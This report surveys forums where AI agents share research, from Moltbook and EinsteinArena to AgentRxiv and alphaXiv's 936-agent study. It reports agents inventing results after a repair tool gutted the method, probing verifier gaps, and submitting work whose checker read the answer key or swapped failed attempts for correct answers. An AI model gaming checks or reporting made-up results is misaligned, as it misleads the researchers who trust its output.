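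A defender of the forum can reply that nobody has to read it. Bolton and Williams expect low-quality AI output to increase, but note that GitHub remains very useful despite its many useless projects. Programmers usually go there for something specific and ignore the rest. Likewise, a paper on Agent4Science takes up no conference reviewer's time unless somebody also submits it to a conference. The forum could even relieve some of the pressure on reviewers by providing another place for AI-written papers.

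This reply works as long as the text stays on the forum and people feel free to ignore it. It works less well once the team starts recommending threads to researchers, because every poor recommendation wastes a person's time. Other agents can read the posts in far less time than people can, so the forum might be worth having even if few humans read it, provided that it improves the agents' research.

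## What other forums have been built for AI agents?

Moltbook, which the Chicago team named as its model, opened on January 28, 2026, as a version of Reddit for AI agents. Its topic groups are called submolts, and the votes on an agent's posts and comments add up to a score called karma. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* that Matt Schlicht, who launched the site, said a personal AI agent had built all of it without any human-written code. Weidener's team later built a scientific forum of its own, partly in response to problems on Moltbook.

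### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook's agents generally run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started as a weekend project in November 2025. Steinberger first named it ClawdBot, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and settled on OpenClaw three days later. The program runs on the user's computer and relies on an outside language model such as Claude or ChatGPT. It can answer emails, manage a calendar and, if the user allows it, post on Moltbook.

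An OpenClaw agent follows instructions in plain text files. SOUL.md describes its personality and principles, and HEARTBEAT.md lists tasks to do at regular intervals without being asked. Other files store memories between sessions or contain skills, which are instructions for particular tasks. Moltbook supplies a skill file with instructions to visit the site about every four hours. On Agent4Science, the persona corresponds to SOUL.md, and a runtime such as Flamebird corresponds to OpenClaw.

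The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. One researcher also showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. By March 3, the site had 2.85 million registered agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) describes a dataset covering most of the site's 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments. In that dataset, only about 175,000 different agents had posted or commented, roughly 6% of the number registered in March.

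*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports that 58% of 68,228 posts from the first twelve days were automated spam for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

Meta nonetheless announced on March 10 that it was buying the site. The team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta did not disclose the price or its plans at the time, as TechRadar's *Meta snaps up AI agent social network Moltbook* noted. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press (2026), the company spoke of "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Meta therefore seems to have been interested in agents that deal with one another on their owners' behalf, which they can do without having interesting discussions.

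### Were the agents really talking to each other?

In Moltbook's first days, agents appeared to claim consciousness, write manifestos against humanity and start a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism. If people told the agents to write these posts, the posts would be weak evidence of what agents do on their own. The same doubt applies to any forum that bars people from posting, because a person can still tell an agent what to write.

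Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to settle the matter by looking at when agents posted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person may prompt it at any time. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Posting exactly every four hours gives a value of 0. Three one-hour gaps and one thirteen-hour gap also average four hours, but give a value well above 1.

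Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, to the first agents that posted about them, and found that none of those agents was clearly autonomous.

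The method probably misses many autonomous agents, because a heartbeat schedules an agent's visits and the agent may not post on each one. If an agent visits every four hours and posts on each visit with probability p, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). This is 0.71 for an agent that posts on half its visits and 0.95 for one that posts on a tenth of them, so the method classes both as unclear even though nobody has intervened. It would class the agent as autonomous only if the agent posted on more than three quarters of its visits.

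This simple model never gives a value above 1, so it can't explain the 54.8%. Human prompting could, but so could other causes. An agent on a laptop stops when its owner shuts the lid, and some agents may publish several posts in one visit. The method can also miss human involvement, since a person could write an advertisement and have an agent post it every four hours.

Li's main check on the method came from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but weaker evidence that those owners were dictating posts, since an owner who checks on an agent often may still let it decide what to write.

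Sources disagree about how much freedom the agents had. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* describes most of them as running autonomously on scheduled tasks, while BBC Science Focus' *The world's first AI-only social media is seriously weird* says people probably prompted most of the content directly. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a middle case, in which people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, interests and posting rules, so the agent works more like a programmable persona than an independent participant. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* says the data can't show whether a given agent is autonomous, because the site doesn't verify this.

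The middle position seems closest to the truth, and it fits Agent4Science well, where people also act mainly through personas. Moltbook's most dramatic posts are therefore poor evidence of what agents would do unprompted, though the many routine posts may well be the agents' own.

Even where agents did act for themselves, they rarely conversed much. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that when one agent commented to another, the other seldom commented back. A scientific argument usually needs at least an objection, an answer and a response to the answer. If agents on Agent4Science behaved like those on Moltbook, the site would contain far less debate than a reader might expect from its 40,000 comments.

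### What agents said about science

For *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, Wieczorek (2026) searched Moltbook in late February for nine words, including "science", "experiment", "paper" and "theory", and collected 357 posts with 2,526 replies.

Wieczorek sorted these texts by subject with BERTopic, a topic-modelling program that doesn't need a predefined list of subjects. A language model first converts each text into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then compresses these to ten numbers per text, finds dense clusters and lists the words that best distinguish each one. A person reads those words and a few typical texts, then names the topic.

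The first run put most of the texts into one topic about the identity and memory of AI agents. Wieczorek ran the program again on that topic alone, which brought the total to 60 topics, and sorted them by hand into ten groups. The largest group, on identity and consciousness, had 1,208 texts. Philosophy had 409, while science, technology and mathematics together had 144. Another 53 were about scientific workflows and infrastructure, such as a plan for agents with library access to fetch papers for others.

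The figure of 1,208 is misleading because it includes 867 texts that the second run classed as noise, meaning that they fitted none of its topics. These texts kept the label of the huge topic from the first run, so they were counted under identity and consciousness. Without them, that group would have 341 texts, fewer than philosophy.

Wieczorek's broader finding, that agents mostly relate science to themselves, probably holds despite this problem, because much of the philosophy is about whether AI has a mind and another large group is about the agents' own software. Wieczorek attributes the pattern to how the agents store memories and reflect on them. Another possible cause is that their files describe them as having a soul and a memory, and they then read a site full of other agents' posts about souls and memories. Threads on Agent4Science start from a paper, which should give agents something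 else to discuss.

Topic modelling cannot show whether any of this talk was good science. A sound argument about quantum mechanics and a nonsensical one use much the same words, so the program would probably put them in the same topic. In a small cancer research topic within the science group, one text mixes remarks about tumours and cryptocurrency trading and asks readers to follow two accounts. One economics topic is about "paper trading" (practising trades with pretend money), which the search presumably picked up because of the word "paper".

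The study's measures of attention don't solve this problem. Posts on philosophy, science and the sociology of AI agents tended to get more comments, while posts on human culture tended to get fewer. Wieczorek's conclusion lists purely scientific content among the less well received subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the result for comments. Either way, attention from agents is poor evidence of quality, and someone would have to check a sample of the claims to find out how good the science was.

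### ClawInstitute

Harvard's Zitnik Lab announced ClawInstitute in March 2026, a week after Meta's purchase of Moltbook became public. Ada Fang and Shanghua Gao, who led the project, connected OpenClaw agents to ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools. *From Models to Scientists* (Gao, Zhu and Zitnik, 2025) describes the library's contents as machine learning models, databases and simulators. ToolUniverse had more than 600 tools in October 2025 and more than 1,000 by March 2026.

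The tools let agents check each other's claims. If one agent claims that a mutation would make a protein more stable, another can look the protein up in a database or run a model that predicts the effect. A prediction can be wrong, but it is evidence that doesn't depend on how well either agent argues.

Agents also review each other's work and revise their skills in response. Gao told John that every agent gradually develops its own version of a skill this way. If ClawInstitute uses skills as OpenClaw normally does, the agent rewrites its instructions while the underlying language model stays the same. For example, an agent criticised for ignoring a protein's structure could add a step to look it up every time. One useful criticism could then improve all the agent's later work, but a mistaken one could do lasting damage, so the method depends on agents being able to tell good criticism from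 bad.

The team tested the forum on protein design, where agents had to find mutations that would make a protein work better. The agents searched protein databases, used biology tools to predict which mutations might help, and proposed some. The researchers then revealed existing laboratory results, which the agents used to choose the next mutations. The proposals improved over several rounds.

Real measurements make this a better test than asking agents to rate each other's ideas. But using old results made the task easier than real research, because nobody had to make a protein, wait for a result or deal with a failed experiment. The agents' models may also have seen some of the published findings in training. John's account doesn't include a comparison with a single agent given the same tools and data, so the improvement may have come from the laboratory results rather than the discussion.

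The team's next system, described in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), has stronger results. Its agents criticised proposed experiments on a shared forum before running them, and improved an existing method for predicting the effects of mutations. Across 217 datasets, the average match between the predicted and measured rankings rose from 0.657 to 0.700, where 1 would be perfect.

Fang acknowledges that the agents on ClawInstitute still need a lot of help from people. They produce nothing useful when they converse without a prompt, and they lack a sense of what makes a good scientific question. Fang also worries that AI models are too similar and too agreeable, and calls coordinating many agents an unsolved problem. Giving them more tools might not help, because agents that all like the same bad idea may never think to test it.

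### Science Beach

Molecule and BIO Protocol are building Science Beach, a forum where both agents and people can post hypotheses rather than finished papers. According to Molecule's *What happens when you give scientific AI agents a research forum*, an agent can pay a separate AI scientist called BIOS to search the literature and develop a hypothesis, in a session lasting from five minutes to eight hours. The agent posts the result, and others criticise it, develop it in another direction or mark it as worth pursuing.

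The forum was small when Weidener and colleagues described it in February 2026, with 52 agents, 924 hypotheses and 2,206 comments. That is about 18 hypotheses per agent, but fewer than three comments per hypothesis. Like Tan, Molecule thinks the hard part now is deciding which hypotheses are worth testing.

In one early trial, an agent with instructions for analysing peptides (short chains of amino acids) proposed a peptide to disrupt the interaction between two proteins, MDM2 and p53. It chose the tools, ran the analysis and assessed the limitations itself, but its operator had to remind it to check intermediate results, tell it when to post and help it install software. Weidener and colleagues call this help administrative rather than scientific. The distinction is not very clear, because knowing when a result is ready to share is part of doing research.

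A more general problem was that agents left unattended for long periods followed their instructions less and less and wandered off topic, which Molecule calls context drift. One likely reason is that a language model reads its instructions along with a growing record of what it has done and read, so after hundreds of posts, a few lines about studying peptides are a tiny part of the text. Molecule gives no figures for how often drift happens or how long it takes, but the operators considered it a larger problem than the quality of the science. They ran a competition with a separate track for agents that could run for a week without drifting, crashing or overspending.

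Drift is an awkward problem for any agent forum because agents are attractive mainly for their ability to work around the clock. It may be less severe on Agent4Science, where each new paper brings an agent back to a specific subject. Regularly restarting agents with their original instructions might also help, but they could lose useful things they had learned from other agents.

Science Beach's operators want to use scores to keep agents on task. An agent would earn computing credits for work that is rigorous, new and useful to others, and a low score could prompt it to return to its instructions. These quality checks were not yet running when Weidener and colleagues wrote their paper. One proposed measure of usefulness is how much other agents engage with and cite a contribution. That looks risky, because votes from other agents had pushed cryptocurrency promotions to the top on Moltbook.

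The operators also plan to offer rewards to laboratories that test promising hypotheses. A laboratory test would be a much better check than a score from other agents, but laboratories could only ever test a small share of the hypotheses. Weidener and colleagues, who acknowledge that they are assessing their own product, say its ability to support productive research remains entirely unproven.

### How the forums compare

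The table shows how each forum worked in early 2026, leaving out features that were only planned.

| Forum | Who may post | What they post | What checks a claim | What humans do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Agents, though people can post through them | Anything, including much spam | Replies and votes | Configure agents, sometimes prompt posts, watch |
| ClawInstitute | Agents | Ideas, critiques and results of computer experiments | Scientific tools and other agents' reviews; existing laboratory data in the protein exercise | Set the direction and supply tools and data |
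| Science Beach | Agents and people | Hypotheses, analyses and comments | Criticism from agents and people; some computer analyses | Configure and steer agents, post and comment |
| Agent4Science | Agents | Papers, mostly AI-written, with reviews and replies | Other agents' reviews and replies | Configure agents, propose some research ideas, watch |

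## Do agents that share their work achieve more than agents working alone?

The ideal test of a research forum would give the same agents the same problem and budget twice, once with access to each other's work and once without. A few teams have done roughly this, with mixed results. But the most impressive discoveries come from EinsteinArena, a forum for mathematics problems, and its creators have not published such a comparison.

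### How EinsteinArena works

EinsteinArena opened on March 19, 2026. Together AI's announcement, *EinsteinArena* (2026), presents the site as a way to study what agents do on a shared platform when they have a goal, unlike the agents on Moltbook. Researchers at Stanford University helped build EinsteinArena.

Most of the problems ask for the best possible construction. One asks agents to place 21 circles in a rectangle of limited size so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Fifteen problems were active in May 2026. Each has a description, a required answer format and a verifier, a program that checks and scores proposed solutions. Agents can download the verifier and run it themselves, so they usually know how good a solution is before they submit it.

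A public leaderboard shows each agent's best solution to each problem, and any agent can download the leading solutions and try to improve them. To take first place, an agent must beat the leader by a minimum margin, which keeps agents from taking turns at the top with tiny improvements.

Each problem also has a discussion board for questions, partial results and accounts of what went wrong. A filter based on Llama Guard, a language model that screens text for harmful content, checks posts before they appear. The filter isn't designed to catch bad mathematics, but the verifier makes this less of a problem.

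Registration includes a small computing task that discourages spam. The server sends the agent a random value, and the agent must find a number to combine with it. When the combination is put through SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, the result must start with k binary zeros. The only known way to find such a number is trial and error, which takes about 2ᵏ guesses on average. If k were 20, one account would take about a million guesses, which is trivial for a computer, but 500,000 accounts would take about 500 billion. Moltbook could have used a similar task to discourage its mass registrations.

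People have no convenient way to submit solutions themselves. According to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), this helps the leaderboard reflect what agents can really do. But the agents' owners don't have to identify themselves or say how much they helped, and at least one of the site's records depended heavily on a human idea.

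### Eleven records of very different sizes

By May 2026, agents had set records on 11 of the 15 problems. One of the smallest improvements was on the Erdős minimum overlap problem. A solution is a curve with heights between 0 and 1 and an average height of one half. The verifier slides the curve's complement (1 minus the curve) along it and measures the largest overlap. The goal is to make this overlap as small as possible. The record fell from 0.380876 to 0.380871, a drop of about 0.001%.

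The gain on the prime number theorem problem was thousands of times larger in percentage terms, from 0.92129 to 0.99490. The score is a lower bound on the ratio of the number of primes up to x to x/log x, as x grows. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that this ratio approaches 1, so the new score adds nothing to what is known about how common primes are. The challenge is to get the score close to 1 with a construction of at most 2,000 numbers.

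Bianchi and colleagues describe all 11 results as better than any previous human or AI solution. But they included the prime number problem because people already had substantially better solutions than AI did, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The earlier figure of 0.92129 came from AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, so it seems safest to call 0.99490 a record for AI. The verifier also tests the problem's main condition at ten million random points instead of everywhere, so a high score is not quite a proof.

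Small gains can be hard to achieve, especially on a problem that several AI systems have already worked on. How the agents made each gain matters more for a test of collaboration.

### From 593 spheres to 604

The site's best-documented success is on the kissing number problem. A kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh, so the kissing number in two dimensions is 6. In three dimensions it is 12.

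The same question makes sense in 11 dimensions, where 11 coordinates give the position of each sphere's centre. If every sphere has a radius of 1, each outer centre must be exactly 2 from the middle, and any two outer centres must be at least 2 apart. An arrangement of 594 outer spheres that meets these conditions proves that the kissing number is at least 594. The best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised this to 592 in 2022, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025.

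A verifier that only answered "valid" or "invalid" would not tell agents whether they were getting closer. EinsteinArena therefore fixed the number of spheres at 594 and scored the total overlap:

C = Σ max(0, 2 − dᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of spheres i and j, and the sum covers every pair. A pair with centres 1.9 apart adds 0.1 to the score, and a pair 2.3 apart adds nothing. A score of exactly 0 means the arrangement is valid.

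An agent called Gradient found an arrangement with an overlap of about 0.156, and for a while agents made small improvements to it. On April 8, another agent, alpha_omega_agents, submitted an arrangement with a different geometry and an overlap of 0.0119. Others downloaded it and reduced the overlap by many orders of magnitude, but not to zero.

An agent called KawaiiCorgi then changed the objective. When two outer spheres just touch, their centres are 2 apart and each is 2 from the middle, so the angle between them is 60°. The dot product of two centres, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, is then exactly 2. KawaiiCorgi therefore minimised

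Σ (cᵢ · cⱼ − 2)²

where cᵢ and cⱼ are the two centres. This presumably covered only the pairs that were supposed to touch, since most pairs should be further apart. When the centres move a tiny distance, their dot products change almost in proportion. Each round of improvement therefore becomes a large set of linear equations, which a standard algorithm called LSQR can solve. The remaining error fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.

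Even an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ makes an arrangement invalid. But KawaiiCorgi found that most of the dot products were now extremely close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1, which suggested that the long decimals were approximating a regular structure. It rounded the values to integers, and the overlap became exactly zero. Computers can check integers exactly, so this confirmed that the arrangement was valid.

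Meanwhile, the team had to repair the verifier. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, too few to tell a very small overlap from none, so they rewrote the check to use 80 digits.

Bianchi and colleagues set agents to build on the first result, an arrangement of 594 spheres. The same methods reached 600 fairly easily. An agent then found that all the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres had 496 spheres in common. It kept those and added 108 others, whose positions involve the square root of 2, for a total of 604.

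So only one of the 11 extra spheres came from the open competition. The other ten relied on methods from the competition but came from follow-up work that the site's creators directed. The result has held up, and a later mathematics paper, *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026), credits the agents with the 604 bound.

### Did the discussion matter?

EinsteinArena could have helped its agents in at least three ways: it attracted many attempts at the same problems, let agents download each other's solutions, and let them talk. Bianchi and colleagues don't compare these agents with isolated ones, so we can't tell from their results how much each factor contributed, or whether one agent with the same total compute would have done as well.

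The case for sharing solutions is good. KawaiiCorgi's method needed a nearly valid arrangement to start from, and KawaiiCorgi downloaded one that alpha_omega_agents had supplied. Otherwise, KawaiiCorgi would have had to find that arrangement itself.

It is harder to tell what the conversation added. In about a third of the posts on the kissing number problem, agents looked for hidden geometric structure, the kind of thinking that led to the integer snapping. But KawaiiCorgi could have noticed the near-integers without reading any of those posts. The team also compared 140 numerical features of each arrangement to work out which submissions were probably based on earlier ones. Two very similar arrangements suggest that one agent built on the other's solution, but not that it read the other's posts.

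The Erdős problem shows that agents can discuss a problem at length without improving on an existing solution. By mid-April, more than ten agents had submitted 22 constructions and opened 37 threads to share results and fix code, but none had beaten the solution from Together AI's internal agents. SimpleTES, an AI system outside the forum, later reached 0.380868, slightly better than the forum's record.

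The second autocorrelation problem offers better evidence that methods spread between agents, although this method came from a person. The goal is to find a function that maximises a certain ratio. *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (justinkang221, 2026), written by the student behind the agent ClaudeExplorer, describes leaving agents to run experiments around the clock until progress stalled. The student then suggested Dinkelbach's method, which replaces maximising a ratio A/B with a series of easier problems. Each step maximises A − λB, where λ is the best ratio so far. This took ClaudeExplorer to the top of the leaderboard, and several agents on the site then discussed the method and reported better scores with it.

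The student also found that a fresh agent given a thorough handover document did better than one that had been working for a long time, because the fresh agent didn't revisit dead ends. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that good notes could provide some of the benefits of a forum even if only one agent uses them.

Progress on kissing numbers doesn't require a public forum either. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that Qiushi Engine, a single research system made up of several agents, improved the lower bound in 19 other dimensions. It often started from arrangements that others had published, which is again better evidence for sharing solutions than for discussing them. In dimension 25, for instance, it reworked a published arrangement of 197,579 spheres to fit in one more.

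### AutoScientists against a single agent

The test of AutoScientists, the later system from the group behind ClawInstitute, comes closer to the ideal. The system's standard team has three analysts that study past results and propose experiments, and six agents that run them. All nine can see the best solution so far, a log of every experiment, a list of dead ends and a forum where they criticise proposals. Gao and colleagues compared this team with Autoresearch, a single agent that proposes and runs one experiment after another, and gave both the same language model and the same budget for experiments.

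On 24 biomedical machine learning tasks, the team beat 74.4% of human entries on average and the single agent beat 66.1%. Most of the difference came from drug discovery, and the two did equally well on protein engineering. The standard errors on the averages were about 6 and 7 points, and nearly all the tasks had only one run, so the overall gap could be much smaller or larger than eight points.

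Another task was to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a level of error that took the single agent 65, but the team's advantage depends on the run. After 50 experiments each, the error was 0.9777 for the team and 0.9790 for the single agent. Gao and colleagues ran the team twice more from the same starting point, and those runs finished at 0.9780 and 0.9795. One of the three team runs did slightly worse than the single agent, even though it included more experiments.

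The team's advantage was clearer when the starting program was already good. The team found seven improvements in 93 experiments, although one was only a more accurate measurement of the starting program. The single agent found none in 100 and never proposed the change that gave the team its first success. This fits the idea that a lone agent keeps trying similar things while a group explores different ones.

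The comparison involving a method for predicting how mutations affect a protein was the most convincing, because the team and the single agent each had three runs. The average correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.838 for the team and 0.809 for the single agent, and the team's worst run beat the single agent's best.

The team and the single agent had equal budgets for experiments, but the team used more tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), though still the same order of magnitude. The extra tokens may be justified when running experiments takes far more resources than generating text. But the single agent might also have improved if it had used more tokens to plan each experiment.

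Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed. Two of these tests are directly relevant to the value of a forum. In one, agents could see each other's results but not comment on them. In the other, they worked alone, with neither comments nor shared records.

| Task | Full system | No comments | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether drugs block a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
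| Predicting communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full system came first on all four tasks in the table, but its lead on the heart channel task disappears when repeat runs are included. Two further runs of the full system scored 0.830 and 0.862, making its average over three runs 0.853, the same as the isolated agents' score.

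The features that helped also varied between tasks. On cell communication, shared records made an enormous difference, while comments had very little effect. On blood proteins, agents that could see each other's results but not discuss them did worse than isolated agents. This may be chance, since each figure comes from one run, or the shared record may have led all the agents toward the same mistake, which none of them could point out. If the shared record was the cause, agents on a site that shares results without criticism could sometimes do worse than agents working alone.

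Larger teams weren't reliably better either. On one protein task, a single agent reached a correlation of 0.593, two agents reached 0.874, four reached 0.835, nine reached 0.670 and fourteen reached only 0.506. These teams had to share a limited computing budget, whereas agents on an open forum bring their own. Still, a forum with 150 agents isn't necessarily more productive than one with 15.

### AgentRxiv and shared papers

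An older experiment tested something closer to NeuriCo's papers. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, March 2025) gave groups of agents, called laboratories, a preprint server of their own. Each laboratory had to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small model even then, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. For every new paper, the laboratory read five earlier papers by agents and five by humans.

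GPT-4o mini started at 70.2% accuracy, and after 40 papers one laboratory had found a prompting technique that scored 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor removed the agents' earlier papers but kept the human ones, accuracy stopped improving at about 73.8%, which is 22 fewer problems solved out of 500 than with them. Three more runs with access to earlier papers averaged 77.4%, so the first result wasn't a fluke.

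In this part of the study, the agents were reading their own laboratory's papers, so the result shows the value of a written memory more than the value of a community. To test the effect of a community, Schmidgall and Moor ran three laboratories at once and let each read the others' papers as soon as they appeared. The best technique scored 79.8%. The three laboratories also passed 76% sooner, after seven papers, compared with 23 for the single laboratory.

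But the three laboratories wrote 120 papers and cost about $280, compared with 40 papers and $92 for one laboratory. With three times as many attempts, the best result would probably be better even if the laboratories shared nothing. The improvement from 78.2% to 79.8% is only eight problems, which is small enough to be luck. The laboratories also sometimes duplicated each other's experiments, because none could see what the others were doing until they published.

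Agents chose their techniques using the same 500 problems that measured their progress, so some of the gains could have been specific to that test. However, the technique that scored 78.2% also raised GPT-4o mini's scores on other tests, so at least part of what the agents had learned was useful elsewhere. On medical exam questions, for example, the model's score rose from 74.9% to 81.6%.

The laboratories read each other's papers but did not review or reply to them. AgentRxiv therefore offers some evidence that sharing papers on Agent4Science could help agents achieve more, but almost none that the discussion threads beneath the papers could.

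### ASCollab and cancer data

ASCollab is the most similar of these systems to Agent4Science, because it has peer review and no verifier. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) gave 16 ASCollab agents data on kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer and a type of lymphoma. They asked the agents for new, well-supported and significant findings, but set no specific question.

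The agents had different specialities and research styles, and worked for 40 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a report, alone or with help from others. Two agents then reviewed each report, and could read its code but not run it. Another agent compared the report with others on similar subjects. The best half of the reports went into an archive that all the agents could search.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the same number of agents with the same computing budget but without the archive or any means of finding collaborators. A human expert then rated the 25 findings from each group that the AI judges had ranked highest, and the connected agents' findings scored higher for both novelty and quality. The connected agents' top 25 had no duplicates, while almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially with others, so the researchers had to filter out duplicates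 to get 25 different ones.

This is encouraging for Agent4Science, given the evidence that AI models tend to cluster around the same ideas. But agents that cannot see each other's work have no way to avoid repeating it. A list of topics already covered might have prevented most of the duplication without reviews or collaboration, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

The ratings are also subjective, since the study's main comparison relied on one expert, who saw only what AI judges had selected. A few findings received outside support. For example, the agents proposed a glucose-transporting protein as a target for treating pancreatic cancer, and human researchers independently published evidence for a link in July 2025, after the model's training data ended. Liu and colleagues still describe all the findings as candidate hypotheses that need laboratory tests.

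### What changes without a verifier

In nearly all of these experiments, though not in ASCollab, a program could score each attempt. That makes collaboration between strangers much easier. An agent on EinsteinArena doesn't need to know whether alpha_omega_agents is reliable, because it can download the arrangement and measure the overlap itself. Bad advice wastes some computing time, but it cannot put a false result at the top of the leaderboard unless the verifier has a flaw.

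Most claims on Agent4Science have no such test. For the causality paper, a program could rerun the code and confirm the 85% figure, but no program can determine whether the questions measure an understanding of causes or whether the answer is worth knowing.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives a similar example from research on how language models work internally. A complete list of the numbers in one part of a model would describe that part accurately, but researchers would learn much more from an explanation of what it does. A verifier could check the list, while judging which explanation is more insightful usually takes someone who knows the field.

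Without a verifier, agents may also learn to produce work that only looks good. Some papers in the AgentRxiv study reported invented results. In some cases, a code-repair tool had removed an error by deleting the core of the method, and the program then printed realistic but made-up scores. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that using a language model to grade drafts made this worse, because it probably gave higher scores to drafts that reported higher accuracy. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any figure. On a forum where agents only read the text, an invented accuracy of 85% could attract praise, citations and follow-up studies.

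Bianchi and colleagues also had to keep strengthening their verifiers because agents tested the limits of the scoring rules and exposed numerical errors. If agents can find gaps in a precise mathematical test, they can probably find them more easily in a reviewer that responds to persuasive writing.

Agent4Science could still rerun every experiment whose code is public and show beside each paper whether the rerun gave the same numbers. Agents could then build on those numbers with more confidence. They would still have to argue about what the numbers mean, and none of the experiments in this section shows that discussion among agents makes them better at that.

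## What happened when 936 agents ran their own research community?

For twelve weeks between mid-August and November 2026, 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared preprint server, reviewed one another's work and talked in chat rooms. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors reported the results in a November 19 preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*. Schmidgall and Moor had run a similar but much smaller experiment in 2025, in which a few groups of agents shared papers. In a newsletter article, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) calls the new study the broadest test so far of a common view among researchers that agents are good at finding mistakes but poor at finding new insights.

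The company alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing scientific papers, led the project with researchers from MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and many other institutions. They started with one laboratory, then expanded to five and later to 35. Each laboratory was a group of agents with human operators, who supplied the hardware, set the budgets and chose the research topics. The rules prohibited operators from writing code, fixing bugs or editing papers, so people influenced the work mostly before it began, as on Agent4Science. But choosing a topic is a large part of research, so the operators deserve some of the credit or blame for the results.

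About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Their research ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to the Hebrew article *936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months* (Blizovsky, 2026). Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with downloadable weights and at most 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models are small by current standards and cheap enough to use that a skeptic can check a result by running the code, but findings about them may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

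Every study came with runnable code and raw data. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. That is about 2,000 numbers per study, far more than a human reviewer could trace.

The alphaXiv agents did not talk much, exchanging around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created, or about ten messages per agent in three months. Agent4Science, by comparison, had about 270 comments per agent by April. The two sites are quite different experiments, because the alphaXiv agents produced about one study for every ten messages they sent.

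### Corrections and audits

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. Agents have little to lose by correcting themselves because they have no careers to protect, while human researchers may delay a correction to avoid embarrassment or losing a grant. The count doesn't include errors that nobody noticed.

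Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Maier lists this among the good habits that appeared without anyone imposing them. That description seems slightly generous, because the change followed a change in rewards. But the effect of rewards is good news for anyone running a forum, since they can choose what to reward. The results also support Bolton and Williams's hope that agents would share the failed experiments that human scientists tend not to publish.

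Some agents audited other studies by recomputing their main findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is a much better record than in Schmidgall's earlier experiment, where some papers contained invented scores. The ledger probably explains much of the improvement, because an agent can't easily invent a number when it has to name a file for each one.

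But recomputing a number from saved output tests only the last step of an experiment. Suppose the code for the causality paper marked wrong answers as right. The output file would list 425 correct answers out of 500, and an auditor who divided the two would confirm the paper's 85%. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to read the code or check individual answers.

### The agents' own journal

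In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with an agent as editor. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in AI model fees, or just under four cents each. At that price, fifty reviews of one paper would cost less than two dollars, but they might be worth little more than a single review if all fifty referees overlook the same things.

When the journal's credit for the AI service ran out, the referees stopped working, so the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it had found that the code in each one didn't match the submission's claims. One study's verifier looked up the answer key. Another study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. An audit of saved outputs would probably have missed that last flaw, because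 the files would have shown only successes. Three submissions are too few to show how common such flaws were.

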